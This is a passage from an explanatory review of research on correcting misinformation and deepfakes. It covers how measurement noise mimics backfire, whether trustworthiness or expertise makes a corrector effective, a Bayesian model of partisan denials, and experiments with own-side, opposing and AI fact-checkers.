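### How noise can look like entrenchment

Even when a correction works on average, some people report believing the falsehood more afterwards. They may be reacting against the correction, or their answers may have shifted for unrelated reasons. Such shifts are more common when a question has low test–retest reliability, meaning that people's answers often differ when they answer it twice with nothing relevant happening in between.

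Suppose 90 people have no settled view on whether a mayor once took a bribe. Each rates their belief as 3, 5 or 7 on a scale from 0 to 10, with equal probability, and does the same three weeks later. In three of the nine equally likely pairs of answers (3 then 5, 3 then 7, and 5 then 7), the second is at least two points higher. We would expect about 30 of the 90 to appear to believe the claim more strongly, even though nothing happened between the two ratings to change their belief.

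Suppose a correction truly lowers everyone's belief by two points, so that the second answers are 1, 3 or 5. One pair in nine (3 then 5) still shows a rise of two points, so about ten people would seem to have become more convinced, even though the correction helped everyone equally. Nobody would seem to have become more convinced if everyone had consistently answered 5 before the correction and 3 after it.

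Swire-Thompson and colleagues found much the same pattern in real data. They asked Americans to rate 21 false statements and 21 true ones from 0 to 10. They then told some participants, but not a control group, whether each statement was true or false, with a short explanation. Everyone rated the statements again three weeks later. They ran the experiment twice, with 388 and 532 people, and counted anyone whose belief in a false statement had risen by at least two points.

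In the first experiment, an average of 12.7% of corrected people showed such a rise in belief on a given statement, compared with 24.0% of the control group, who saw no correction. The share of apparent backfirers was not significantly higher with a correction than without one on any statement in either experiment. The rise in the control group was not all noise, because seeing a statement twice made people believe it slightly more.

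Apparent backfire was most common for the least reliable statements. The correlation between a statement's reliability and its share of backfirers was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Backfire was no more common for statements that people found important or believed strongly, which is where worldview backfire should be most common. In the second experiment, corrections of strongly believed statements backfired less.

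An earlier review by Briony Swire-Thompson, Joseph DeGutis and David Lazer fits this explanation. Single-question measures, which are usually less reliable than sets of questions, made up only half of the measures they reviewed but accounted for 81% of the backfire effects they found.

The argument has limits. Nyhan and Reifler questioned each student only once, so nobody could give a higher answer the second time. In a study like theirs, noise instead makes the averages of small subgroups vary, though it mostly cancels out in large randomised groups. Low reliability can also mean that people are undecided, rather than that the question is bad. Novel statements were less reliable in the 2022 study, and with only 21 statements the researchers couldn't fully separate the two. Most viewers of a new deepfake of a little-known official would be similarly undecided, so researchers should expect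 many false backfirers among them.

### What could still backfire

Nyhan now calls backfire effects "extremely rare in practice". Some researchers, including Schwarz, still argue that they occur, and in a few cases the evidence does not rule them out.

A correction may backfire when people have never heard the falsehood, because it can introduce them to the idea. The right comparison is with people who saw neither the falsehood nor the correction. Ullrich Ecker, Stephan Lewandowsky and Matthew Chadwick (2020) found a small backfire of this kind in one experiment but generally not in others. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suggest that fact-checkers may want to leave largely unknown misconceptions alone, mainly because their time is better spent elsewhere. Correcting a deepfake that few people have seen carries the same risk, since it spreads the accusation to people who would otherwise have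 missed it.

Corrections may also affect attitudes and intentions differently from beliefs. In some of Nyhan and Reifler's vaccine studies, hesitant people who read that vaccines don't cause autism did not believe the myth more, but they sometimes became less willing to vaccinate. Measuring only belief would have made those corrections look harmless.

Backfire among very committed people is harder to rule out. The samples in the 2022 study were more educated and more liberal than the American population, and the researchers did not seek out extreme conspiracy believers. They also did not test whether a correction backfires when it feels like an acute threat, or when a falsehood is central to someone's identity. As The Logic of Science points out, a group's average can improve even if a few members come to believe the falsehood more strongly. But if corrections commonly caused this, belief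 should have risen in more people in the 2022 study's corrected group than in its control group, and it rose in about half as many.

Much of this research is American, but the fact-checks that Porter and Wood tested in Argentina, Nigeria and South Africa also improved accuracy, as did those that Porter and colleagues tested in ten countries. These results make it unlikely that corrections generally backfire outside the West. However, they are averages over whole samples, so they could miss worldview backfire, which would be expected in groups with a stake in the falsehood, such as supporters of one party or members of one faith.

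The bigger problem seems to be that the effects of corrections fade. In April 2011 Barack Obama released his long-form birth certificate to answer the false claim that he was born outside the United States. Belief that he was born in the United States rose immediately but fell back to its earlier level by 2012. Nyhan attributes such reversals partly to politicians and media who keep repeating the falsehood to people who share their politics. He expects messages from like-minded politicians and activists, including false ones, to affect beliefs for longer than summaries of the facts do. He therefore recommends giving more of a voice to accurate speakers with credibility inside a party or community, such as Katharine Hayhoe, an evangelical climate scientist.

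## How the credibility of the corrector changes the result

Nyhan's advice to give accurate insiders more of a voice assumes that the same correction works better from some people than from others. Psychologists divide credibility into trustworthiness, or how willing a speaker seems to tell the truth, and expertise, or how able they seem to know it. An honest neighbour may know nothing about video editing, while a forensic analyst on a politician's payroll may know a lot about it and still mislead people. The experiments that tested which quality matters more for corrections used written claims, not deepfakes.

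### Trustworthiness against expertise

In the best-known experiments, by Guillory and Geraci (2013), participants read a report that a politician had taken a bribe, followed by a retraction from someone of high or low credibility. Participants referred to the bribe less often when the source of the retraction was more credible. Guillory and Geraci then varied trustworthiness and expertise separately, holding the other at a moderate level. More trustworthy correctors reduced the influence of the bribe story, but more expert ones did not. Credibility had a fairly large effect, explaining about 14% of the variation in answers not explained by other factors (partial η² = 0.145, averaged over two of the experiments).

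Their earlier study (2010) suggests why honesty matters. Most participants thought the retraction was meant to correct a mistake, but a sizeable minority suspected a cover-up and relied more on the original claim. In a study of vaccine misinformation, Pluviano and colleagues (2020) also found that trustworthiness mattered and expertise did not.

In *Can you believe it?*, Ecker and Antonio (2021) point out a weakness in the 2013 test of expertise. The supposed experts included the accused politician and his campaign manager, and the non-experts included the wife of his political rival. These people differ mainly in how close they were to the events, and all of them have a reason to lie.

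Ecker and Antonio designed a cleaner test. In their first experiment, 53 students read six short news stories, each with a claim such as that pollution from a mining company had killed the fish in a river. In five of the stories, someone later retracted the claim. Another group had already rated possible correctors, such as a water department biologist or an employee of the mine, on trustworthiness and expertise, so the researchers could choose ones who differed clearly in one or both. After a ten-minute unrelated task, the students answered questions that measured how much they still relied on each claim, scored from 0 to 10.

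| | Low expertise | High expertise |
|---|---|---|
| Low trustworthiness | 5.04 | 5.19 |
| High trustworthiness | 4.37 | 4.33 |

The score without any retraction was 5.31. Trustworthiness lowered it by nearly 0.8 points (partial η² = 0.14) and expertise made no detectable difference, so a retraction from an expert whom readers distrusted had almost no effect. R cannot be calculated because the experiment had no version without the false claim. When asked directly, students said they believed the retractions about equally whoever issued them. This is odd, because those ratings should have differed if trustworthiness works by making a retraction more believable.

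The result did not hold up in a second experiment, with 68 students. The score was 3.13 in a version without the false claim, 4.93 with the claim and no retraction, 5.24 after a retraction from a trustworthy expert, and 5.88 after one from an untrustworthy expert. The difference between the two retractions was in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and neither retraction reduced the claim's influence. For the trustworthy expert, R is about 1.2. Ecker and Antonio suspect that the procedure caused this, because students had to rate the credibility of every message as they read it, which may have made them more sceptical of the retractions. The retractions also denied the claim without giving reasons.

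Other research is also mixed. The 2022 study *Vaccination against misinformation* found that trustworthy correctors did no better than expert ones. A 2020 meta-analysis by Walter and Tukachinsky found that the credibility of a falsehood's original source strongly affected how much of its influence survived correction, while the corrector's credibility had no significant effect. It is reasonable to think that a corrector's trustworthiness matters more than expertise, but the evidence comes from a few fairly small experiments.

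Some support comes from studies of attacks on the source of a falsehood. Ecker, Prike and colleagues (2024), in *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation*, describe an experiment by Barnes and colleagues. In that experiment, accusing a scientist of a conflict of interest or of faking data reduced belief in the scientist's claims as much as disputing the claims did, but calling the scientist sloppy had no effect.

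### When expertise helps

Susmann and Wegener (2022), in *The independent effects of source expertise and trustworthiness on retraction believability*, thought that earlier studies had missed the effect of expertise because many of their experts had something to gain from the retraction. They used the warehouse fire scenario again, with 226 online participants. A police investigator reported no evidence of paint or gas cylinders in the room. Some participants read that he had over 20 years' experience and had investigated hundreds of fires, and others that he had less than a year's experience and was investigating his first. Half of each group also read that he owned a lot of stock in the company, and that the stock would lose much of its value if the materials had been there.

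When Anderson had no stake in the company, readers rated the veteran's retraction about 0.8 points more believable than the novice's on a seven-point scale. They also believed the false claim less after the veteran's retraction, by a similar amount. When he owned stock in the company, his experience no longer reduced belief in the claim, and readers found the veteran's retraction slightly less believable than the novice's.

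The veteran also seemed more honest than the novice, so Susmann and Wegener had to adjust for this statistically. In a second study, with 353 students, they varied honesty as well. Some students read that Anderson always told the truth, even when it hurt him, and others that he was rumoured to lie when it suited him. Without the stock, a reputation for honesty made his retraction about 1.2 points more believable, and experience made it about 0.7 points more believable. With the stock, experience made no difference. Expertise therefore seems to help, but less than honesty and only when the expert has nothing to gain. Everyone in both studies read a retraction, so the studies can't show how much any corrector reduced the falsehood's influence.

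If viewers respond to videos in the same way, expertise would do little to help a forensic analyst hired by the politician in the deepfake, but would help an analyst with no connection to the politician more.

### Fact-checkers and broadcasters in 16 countries

In *When are Fact-Checks Effective?*, van Erkel, van Aelst and colleagues (2024) compared fact-checks attributed to two sources, with about 1,000 participants in each of 16 European countries. In spring 2022, participants read an invented news article in which their country's populist radical right party claimed that asylum requests in Europe had risen dramatically in 2020. Requests had actually fallen slightly. Most participants then read a fact-check that cited figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. It was attributed to either the national public broadcaster or EuroFacts, an independent fact-checker that the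 researchers had made up. Everyone then estimated the change in asylum requests, from 1 (strongly decreased) to 5 (strongly increased).

The fact-checks lowered the average answer by 1.29 points, and they worked in every country. The effects of the broadcaster's and EuroFacts' fact-checks differed by only 0.03 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers had expected the broadcaster to do better because people know it and, in most of these countries, tend to trust it.

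Personal trust in the broadcaster mattered a little. Participants rated that trust from 0 to 10. Among those who gave it 0, the EuroFacts version lowered belief by about 0.18 points more than the broadcaster's. Among those who gave it between 6 and 9 there was no difference, and among those who gave it 10, about 11% of the sample, the broadcaster's version worked slightly better. Even for the most distrustful people, the gain from a better messenger was only about a seventh of the fact-check's average effect. How much a country as a whole trusted its broadcaster made no detectable difference.

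Support for the party behind the claim also had a limited effect on how well the fact-checks worked. They lowered belief by 1.40 points among people who would never vote for the party and by 1.04 points among its strongest supporters. Naming the party in the fact-check made no difference.

These results probably understate what a messenger can do. A fictional organisation has no reputation, and a public broadcaster is not an in-group messenger the way a politician from the viewer's own party is. The study covered one topic and measured belief straight after the fact-check. Every group read the article, so the researchers could not calculate R.

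### People often don't notice the corrector

A messenger's reputation can help only if people notice who is speaking. In the 16-country study, 78.7% of those who read a fact-check remembered its verdict that the claim was false, but only 63.9% remembered who had published the fact-check.

Amazeen and Krishna (2023), in *Processing Vaccine Misinformation*, use the term "source blindness" for this failure to take in who a message comes from. They showed 760 American adults a Facebook post about a boy who supposedly developed autism after a vaccine. Most participants also saw a correction in a comment underneath, from a doctor, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a friend or someone unnamed. The instructions told participants to read carefully because there would be questions about the authors, but only 68% could pick out the commenter from five options.

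| Who made the correction | Share who remembered correctly |
|---|---|
| CDC | 86% |
| Doctor | 85% |
| Unnamed person | 69% |
| Friend | 33% |

The low figure for friends suggests that corrections within a chat group work poorly, but it probably understates their effect. Participants had to imagine that an anonymous comment came from a friend, whereas they would recognize a real friend's name and photograph. A politician who delivers a correction on camera is also harder to miss than a line of text above a comment.

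Amazeen and Krishna predicted that the doctor would be the most effective corrector, but the doctor was not, even among participants who remembered who had made the comment. The result among those who remembered is weaker evidence than the overall result, because people who remember a source may differ from those who don't, so the groups are no longer random.

Source blindness may help explain why messenger effects in experiments tend to be small. If a trusted messenger lowered belief by an extra 0.3 points among people who noticed them, and 64% noticed, the average gain would be about 0.2 points. Some researchers have found that a corrector's credibility affects how people process a message only when instructions tell them to pay attention to it. People scrolling through social media get no such instructions, so the average is the relevant figure for anyone planning a real correction.

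### What a rational viewer would do

Someone who trusts the original source of a claim more than the person denying it has no good reason to abandon the claim completely. In *Relative source credibility affects the continued influence effect*, Hey, Schaper and Bayen (2025) describe the continued influence of a retracted claim as rational when the retractor is less credible than the original source. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a belief should change.

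Let H mean that the event in the video happened, and F that the messenger says the video is fake. Bayes' theorem gives the probability of each possibility once the messenger has spoken:

P(H given F) = P(F given H) × P(H) / P(F)

P(not H given F) = P(F given not H) × P(not H) / P(F)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(F) and leaves

posterior odds = prior odds × P(F given H) / P(F given not H)

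The odds of an event are the probability that it happened divided by the probability that it did not. Prior odds describe the viewer's belief before the messenger speaks, and posterior odds describe it afterwards. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is the probability that the messenger would say "fake" if the event had happened, divided by the probability that they would say it if it had not. A ratio of 1 means the statement should not change the viewer's belief.

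Suppose a video damages a politician from party A, and a viewer is 70% sure that the event it shows happened. For simplicity, assume the video is genuine if and only if the event happened. The viewer's prior odds that the video is genuine are then 0.7 / 0.3, or about 2.33.

A leading figure in party B, the rival party, says the video is fake. The viewer thinks this person would say so 80% of the time if the video were fake, but only 10% of the time if it were real, because party B benefits from the scandal. The likelihood ratio is 0.10 / 0.80 = 0.125, and the posterior odds are about 0.29. The viewer's belief should therefore fall to about 23%.

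Now suppose the denial comes from a leading figure in party A instead. The viewer thinks this person would call the video fake 95% of the time if it were fake and 90% of the time if it were real. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.95, or about 0.95, so belief should fall only to about 69%.

The likelihood ratio does not depend on how often the messenger speaks up. If the party B figure would call a fake video fake only 8% of the time and a real one fake 1% of the time, the ratio is still 0.125. Politicians may rarely defend their opponents, but when one does, the correction should be just as convincing.

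For supporters of party A, the in-group messenger is the party A figure, whose denial is close to worthless as evidence. For supporters of party B, it is the party B figure, whose denial is strong evidence. With a partisan video like this one, an in-group messenger's denial is therefore informative only when it goes against their own side's interest. This limits the proposal less than it might seem to, since supporters of party B are probably the people most inclined to believe the video.

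The probabilities in the formula are the viewer's own estimates, and shared identity may affect them. A loyal supporter of party A might think their party's leader would usually admit to a real scandal, and would call a real video fake only 40% of the time. If the supporter still put the chance of the leader calling a fake video fake at 95%, their belief that the video is real should fall from 70% to about 50%. A loyal viewer can therefore respond rationally, given their own estimates, even when the leader's word deserves much less weight.

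The same formula shows how honesty and expertise should combine. Suppose that an honest corrector says what they believe, while a dishonest one says "fake" regardless. An expert judges correctly whether a video is fake 90% of the time, and a layperson 60% of the time. A viewer who was 70% sure of the event should then end up with these beliefs:

| | Corrector is 90% likely to be honest | Corrector is 10% likely to be honest |
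|---|---|---|
| Expert | 33% | 68% |
| Layperson | 63% | 70% |

Expertise should make a large difference when the viewer thinks the corrector is honest and almost none otherwise. That matches what Susmann and Wegener found when they gave the investigator a financial stake.

### Where people depart from the formula

In the table above, an honest layperson has little effect. But the students in Ecker and Antonio's first experiment responded as strongly to trustworthy non-experts as to trustworthy experts. People may not always consider whether an honest person is in a position to know. This matters for deepfakes because a priest or local councillor usually can't tell whether a video is fake just by watching it. Their word should count for more if they are passing on a forensic analyst's findings or were present at the event the video supposedly shows.

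The continued influence effect may be another departure from rationality. O'Rear and Radvansky (2020) suggested that it might arise only among people who don't believe the retraction, which would make it much easier to call rational. But in Ecker and Antonio's second experiment, 23 students gave the trustworthy expert's retraction the highest possible credibility rating, and their average score was still 4.83, compared with 3.13 for stories that never contained the false claim. A top rating on a four-point scale doesn't imply certainty, so a little lingering belief would be reasonable, but this gap is large.

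Whether people learn about a source's credibility before or after reading its statement also matters more than it should. In *The continued influence effect and situation models* (Hey, Schaper and Bayen, 2026), 435 people in the UK read that fish had died in a river. One reporter blamed a pharmaceutical company for illegally dumping chemicals, and another later said there was no evidence of this. The researchers described each reporter either as a professional journalist who had got a story right or as a blogger who had spread something false. Some participants read each description just before the reporter's statement, while others read it only after they had seen the statement and answered questions about the story.

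About 45 minutes later, participants rated how far they agreed with the original claim. When they had known about the reporters in advance, a credible retractor reduced the claim's influence considerably (partial η² = 0.12), and a credible accuser increased it by a similar amount. When they had found out only afterwards, neither reporter's credibility had a detectable effect. Someone following Bayes' theorem would reach the same belief in either order. People seem to use a speaker's credibility while taking in the message, and not to reweigh the message when they learn more. So a correction should probably begin by saying who is speaking and why they deserve trust.

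People also tend to believe sources they know nothing about. In the same experiment, participants who knew only the accuser's name accepted the accusation about as readily as those who had read that he was a reliable journalist. Amazeen and Krishna found something similar for corrections, where the unnamed commenter seemed slightly more credible than the doctor to people who remembered the source. Deepfakes often reach viewers with no sign of who made them, and if viewers treat videos as they treat written claims, the missing source may not make them more skeptical.

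Telling people about the source of a falsehood can undo some of this. In an experiment by Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 292 people read invented news stories, some of which later revealed that the source of a false claim had a conflict of interest. The disclosure reduced the claim's influence even when nobody said the claim was wrong. A direct correction worked better, and the two together worked best. This is another reason for anyone correcting a deepfake to say who made it.

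## Corrections from one's own political side

Much of the advice about partisan messengers goes back to an experiment on the false claim that health reform would create "death panels". In August 2009 Sarah Palin, the former Republican vice-presidential candidate, wrote on Facebook that under President Obama's reform a "death panel" of officials would decide who deserved care. Within a week, 86% of Americans had heard the claim. Like nearly all the evidence on partisan messengers, the experiment used written claims, not deepfakes.

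### A Republican against a Republican rumour

In May 2010, two months after Congress passed health care reform, the political scientist Adam Berinsky randomly divided 1,596 Americans into five groups (*Rumors and Health Care Reform*). One group read nothing, and another read a news story in which opponents of the reform warned of death panels. The other three read the same story with a non-partisan correction, which described what the law said about end-of-life care and quoted the American Medical Association. For two of these groups, the story ended with a quote from a politician who had helped write the provisions, either John Isakson, a Republican senator, or Earl Blumenauer, a Democratic congressman. Everyone then said whether they thought the reform required elderly patients to meet government officials to discuss "end of life" options, including euthanasia.

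| Share who rejected the rumour | No story | Rumour only | Non-partisan correction | Same, plus Republican | Same, plus Democrat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone (1,596) | 50% | 45% | 57% | 58% | 54% |
| Attentive readers (876) | 57% | 46% | 60% | 69% | 60% |
| Attentive readers who answered again, at first (696) | 58% | 43% | 58% | 68% | 61% |
| The same 696 people, a week later | 57% | 43% | 51% | 58% | 53% |

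In the full sample, the corrections worked, but the politician quoted made little difference. Quoting Isakson, the Republican, added one point to the effect of the non-partisan correction, and quoting Blumenauer, the Democrat, reduced it by three. Neither difference was statistically significant. Berinsky concentrated on the 876 people who passed two attention checks, because people who skim an article will miss a name at the end. Among them, Isakson's quote added nine points, which just missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). The nine-point gap between the Republican and the Democrat was not significant either.

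The quote from Isakson, a Republican, had the largest effect on Democrats as well as on Republicans, although the party subgroups were small. Shared party can't explain why Democrats responded to him. Berinsky argues that people believe politicians who speak against their own side's interest, as Bayes' theorem would also predict. By denying the rumour, Isakson gave up a useful way to attack Obama.

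People who cite the experiment often leave out this point. Quaranta and Arrigoni (2025), in *Politicians' misinformation, its correction, and partisanship in Italy*, describe it as showing that corrections work better when they come from one's own side. EGAP's *How to Handle Rumors*, a brief for practitioners, states that "non-partisan corrections do not work", but in the full sample the non-partisan correction raised rejection of the rumour from 45% to 57%. Berinsky (2017) writes in his own brief that who debunks a rumour is just as important as how, although his figures suggest that the content of the correction accounted for most of the effect.

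The effects also faded, and a week later the differences between the five groups were no longer statistically significant. People who had read the Republican's quote rejected the rumour about as often as those who had read nothing, so R, the share of the rumour's influence that survived, was close to zero, compared with about 0.4 for the non-partisan correction. A gap of that size would matter if it is real, but with about 140 people in each group it may be due to chance.

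Support for the health reform is this experiment's closest equivalent to an attitude towards the person in a deepfake, since the rumour was an accusation against the reform. Among attentive readers, 51% of those who had read nothing supported the reform, compared with 42% of those who read only the rumour, 48% of those who also read the Republican's denial and 37% of those who also read the Democrat's. Berinsky calls the last figure a backlash, but the drop from 42% to 37% was not statistically significant, so the experiment is only weak evidence that a Democrat's denial does harm.

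### Changed beliefs, unchanged votes

In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire, Berinsky and colleagues (2017) asked 1,776 Americans, a year before the 2016 presidential election, to rate their belief in four false and four true statements Donald Trump had made while campaigning. They then read short explanations, citing non-partisan sources, of why each statement was true or false. Trump's Republican supporters believed the false statements less after the corrections, though their belief had partly returned a week later. They were about as likely to vote for him as before.

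This is again a difference between event belief and attitude, but the finding doesn't transfer directly to deepfakes. Trump's supporters learned that their candidate had said false things, and they may not have minded. A viewer who learns that a bribery video is fake loses the evidence that the politician did anything wrong. Participants in the experiment also saw as many true statements as false ones, and Swire and colleagues suggest that confirming the true ones may have helped Trump as much as the corrections hurt him.

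In July 2016, the researchers varied the source of the correction with 960 new participants. They introduced the same explanation with "According to Republicans", "According to Democrats" or "According to a non-partisan fact-checking website". Attributing it to Republicans lowered belief in the false statements slightly more than the other two attributions did, but the source explained less than 1% of the variation in answers. The difference came mostly from the 100 Republicans who didn't support Trump, a pattern the researchers found only by looking at subgroups afterwards. Neither Trump's supporters nor Democrats responded differently to the three sources.

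The Republican label might have had less effect here than Isakson's quote did for two reasons. The label named nobody, so a reader had no particular person to trust. Swire and colleagues also point out that not all of their statements were as close to the Republican party's core interests as the health reform was.

### Corrections from the other side

The best-known evidence for entrenchment comes from three experiments by Diego Reinero, Elizabeth Harris and colleagues, which used Twitter posts and had 1,217 participants in total. According to Nieman Lab, participants read a false political tweet and rated how much they believed it on a 100-point scale, then rated their belief again after seeing another account correct the tweet.

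The first experiment used accounts of famous politicians such as Barack Obama and Ted Cruz, and the corrector and the person who posted the falsehood always belonged to opposite parties. The other experiments used accounts of lesser-known party figures and ordinary Twitter users, and the correction could come from the participant's own side, the other side or a neutral account. On average, corrections from famous politicians lowered belief by 3.7 points, those from lesser-known ones by 9.3 points and those from ordinary users by 5.9 points.

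Participants responded more to corrections from their own side or a neutral account than to corrections from the other side. After a correction, about half of the ratings moved towards the truth, a quarter did not change and a quarter moved away from the truth. Reinero and colleagues call the last group backfires, and report that these were 52% more likely when the corrector came from the other party, and 93% more likely with the famous politicians.

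The 93% is hard to interpret. Correctors in that experiment always contradicted a politician from the opposing party, so participants who saw a corrector from the other party also saw their own party's politician contradicted. Their extra resistance could be a reaction to the corrector or a defence of the politician.

The 52% difference in backfires between opponents' and own-side corrections may not show entrenchment. Ratings are noisy, so some people will give a higher rating after a correction that lowered their belief, and more will do so when the correction is weaker. Suppose the noise in the change between ratings has a standard deviation of 15 points. If an own-side correction lowers everybody's belief by 10 points, about 25% of people will still give a higher rating afterwards. If an opponent's correction lowers everybody's belief by 4.5 points, about 38% will. That is roughly 52%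 more apparent backfires, even though neither correction raised anyone's belief. Settling the question would require a group who rated the tweet twice without seeing a correction.

The experiments do support the claim that corrections from the other side work less well. Duke, who worked on the experiments, puts more weight on another result in *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*. Seeing a falsehood come from one's own party affected belief about five times as much as a correction did. Democrats and Republicans still differed widely in their beliefs after being corrected.

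### Vouching for an election

Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025), in *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, tested corrections of Trump's false claims of fraud in the 2020 election, which he was actively spreading as leader of the Republican Party. Shortly before the 2022 US midterm elections, they randomly assigned about 3,760 people to read one of three texts. One reported that Republican judges and officials had rejected Trump's claims. Another, a prebunking message, warned people that they might see false claims and explained how officials keep elections secure. The third was an unrelated placebo.

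Among Republicans, 32.5% of those who read the placebo said Joe Biden was definitely or probably the rightful winner, compared with 43.8% of those who read about the Republican judges and officials and 38.5% of those who read the prebunking message. An 11-point rise is large for a few paragraphs of text on a subject people had argued about for two years. The effects were generally larger among Republicans and Trump supporters than among others, partly because so many of the others already fully accepted the result.

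By December the researchers could no longer detect most of the effects of the Republican sources, but those effects may have persisted. The later estimates were not measurably different from the first ones, and nearly half of the participants had dropped out by January, which made small effects harder to detect.

Carey and colleagues ran a parallel experiment in Brazil after the 2022 presidential election. It had 2,949 participants, according to Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine. The correction reported that allies of Jair Bolsonaro, the defeated president, had accepted the result. Its effects were less consistent than those of the prebunking message, which increased confidence in the vote and reduced belief in fraud.

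Neither experiment shows how much the messenger's party mattered, because neither gave some participants the same facts from Democrats or without a named source. Republicans who had not heard of the court rulings against fraud claims may have responded to the rulings themselves, which are evidence regardless of who appointed the judge. Still, the results show that this kind of correction can influence the people most inclined to believe the falsehood. It also seems fairly safe to try, since Democratic Erosion's *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation* (2024), a brief on nine interventions, concludes that corrections of election falsehoods don't make people distrust truthful information.

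### When the source's politics add little

Newspapers with a known political leaning provide a milder test of in-group corrections than politicians do. In *Correcting campaign misinformation*, Horvath, Stevens and colleagues (2024) showed voters a fact-check during the 2017 British general election. It addressed the claim that migrants from the European Union had put unprecedented pressure on the National Health Service, and explained that new treatments, inflation and wages cost the service far more. The researchers attributed the fact-check to *The Guardian*, a left-leaning newspaper, to *The Daily Telegraph*, a right-leaning one, or to an independent fact-checking organisation. A control group answered the question again without seeing the fact-check.

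On a five-point scale, the fact-check moved the 1,841 participants towards the truth by 0.28 points when it came from *The Guardian*, 0.30 from the *Telegraph* and 0.19 from the independent organisation. These effects did not differ statistically significantly. About 16 days later all three had disappeared, with none larger than 0.06.

The one exception was that people who had voted to leave the European Union in the 2016 referendum resisted the fact-check when it came from *The Guardian*, but accepted it from the *Telegraph* and from the independent organisation. Whether people planned to vote Conservative made no such difference. Resistance depended on the identity the claim was about, so a communicator who matched messengers to viewers by party would have missed this effect.

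Wang and Feldman (2025), in *Source Matters*, found something similar with corrective tags on Twitter in the United States. Tags from a politically friendly source worked no better than other tags, while tags from an unfriendly source or from Twitter itself were less persuasive, especially to Democrats. Republicans believed the falsehoods more than Democrats did, whoever corrected them. Most participants paid little attention to the source, which probably reduced its effect.

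In other experiments, the source's politics made no visible difference. *Separate Effects of Correction Formats and News Source Trustworthiness*, a preprint, reports two experiments in which Democrats and Republicans read false headlines and then corrections from outlets such as Fox News and CNN. Within each party, belief fell to the same level whichever outlet corrected the headline. Remembering the correction mattered more, since false beliefs were consistently less common among people who later recognised it.

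*Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation* (Lee, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested fact-checkers whose bias was stated openly. Some of the 216 American participants read about a "Blue Fact-Checker" that leaned liberal and often labelled conservative politicians' statements false. Others read about a "Red Fact-Checker" with the opposite leaning. Participants then rated the accuracy of headlines from 1 to 7, and the fake ones carried a label and an explanation from their assigned fact-checker. Because the labels appeared with the headlines, they were, strictly speaking, warnings.

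| Average accuracy rating of fake headlines | No fact-checker | Own side's fact-checker | Other side's fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fake headlines | 3.31 | 2.34 | 2.31 |
| Headlines that suited the participant's politics | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Headlines that suited the other side | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

People most need help with headlines that suit their politics. For those headlines, the fact-checker from their own side lowered the rating by 1.60 points and the one from the opposing side lowered it by 1.43, a difference that was not statistically significant. So a fact-checker that people knew to be biased against them was still about 90% as effective as one biased in their favour.

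For headlines that suited the other side, only the other side's fact-checker lowered ratings significantly. Conservatives gave their lowest ratings of all when a liberal fact-checker rejected a liberal falsehood and so, like Isakson, spoke against their own side's interest. But each group had only about 70 people, and liberals didn't clearly show the same pattern.

Loyalty to the politician who spreads a falsehood may matter more than the identity of the corrector. In 2024, Quaranta and Arrigoni showed 1,984 Italians false statements by three politicians, with or without a correction from an official source or a fact-checking website. Neither corrector belonged to a party. One statement, by Five Star Movement leader Giuseppe Conte, was that Italians work the longest hours in the European Union. On a scale from 0 to 10, average agreement with this idea was 5.19 among people who hadn't read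 his claim and 6.08 among those who read it uncorrected. It was about 5.0 with the official correction and about 5.2 with the fact-checkers' correction, so on average both removed the whole effect.

People with very warm feelings towards the Five Star Movement still tended to agree with Conte after the official correction, but not after the fact-checkers' correction. The researchers found little such resistance on the other two subjects, the minimum wage and Covid-19 vaccination. The strongest supporters of Elly Schlein's Democratic Party accepted the correction of her statement about wages, but less fully than people who disliked the party.

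### Party leaders in India and Pakistan

If shared party helps at all, a popular leader should be the most effective messenger. In Uttar Pradesh, India, and Punjab, Pakistan, Sumitra Badrinathan, Simon Chauchard and Niloufer Siddiqui tested corrections of rumours about religious minorities, of the kind that mobs use to justify attacks. According to Nordquist's summary for the American Political Science Association, participants listened at home to recordings in the style of a news broadcast. In the corrected version, the newsreader explained at length that several media outlets had found the story untrue. These neutral corrections reduced belief in the rumours and support for vigilante violence in both countries.

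The researchers also showed some people tweets from political leaders. A tweet by Imran Khan, the former prime minister of Pakistan, lowered support for vigilantism. A tweet in which Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, called for calm after a cow killing did not.

These experiments don't show that Khan has more influence over his followers than Modi has over his. Cow slaughter is an unusually sensitive subject in India, and it was the only one on which even the neutral correction failed to lower support for violence. A call for calm also differs from a denial because it asks people not to act on a rumour but doesn't tell them the rumour is false. And each leader is an in-group messenger for only part of his country. The most useful comparison would be between neutral and partisan correctors on the same rumour. In these experiments, the plain news broadcast was more dependable than the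 partisan corrections.

### AI as a source outside both camps

Partisans who are suspicious of human fact-checkers might be less suspicious of an AI system, because it belongs to no party. Hegemann (2025), in *AI fact-checks may be the best way to reduce Republicans' engagement*, tested this with 1,450 Republicans on a simulated social media site. They saw posts endorsing statements Trump had actually made, most of them false. Some posts carried a fact-checking label from an AI system, independent fact-checkers or other users (known as Community Notes).

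People reacted to, reposted or commented on 57.5% of unlabelled posts, and labelling lowered this by 1.8 percentage points. AI labels were the most effective on false posts, and labels from independent fact-checkers had no reliable effect. Hegemann suggests that Republicans may see AI as less biased than human fact-checkers. If so, AI has an advantage because Republicans don't penalize it as a member of the other side, not because they trust it as one of their own.

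The effects are small, and engagement doesn't necessarily reflect belief, since people may comment on a post to mock it or scroll past one they believe. Earlier evidence also conflicts with these findings. Hegemann cites a 2020 study in which AI labels made Republicans more likely to share false information, and Lee and colleagues cite 2024 research in which people rated labels from professional fact-checkers as more effective than labels from algorithms. Opinions of AI have shifted quickly between these studies and could shift again, particularly if people come to associate an AI system with the politics of the company that runs it.

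### In-group bonus or out-group penalty

A finding that own-side corrections beat opponents' corrections can mean two quite different things. Suppose that people see a fake video of a mayor taking a bribe, and that their average belief in the bribe is I after a correction from their own side, O after one from the other side and N after one from a neutral source. Then

in-group bonus = N − I

out-group penalty = O − N

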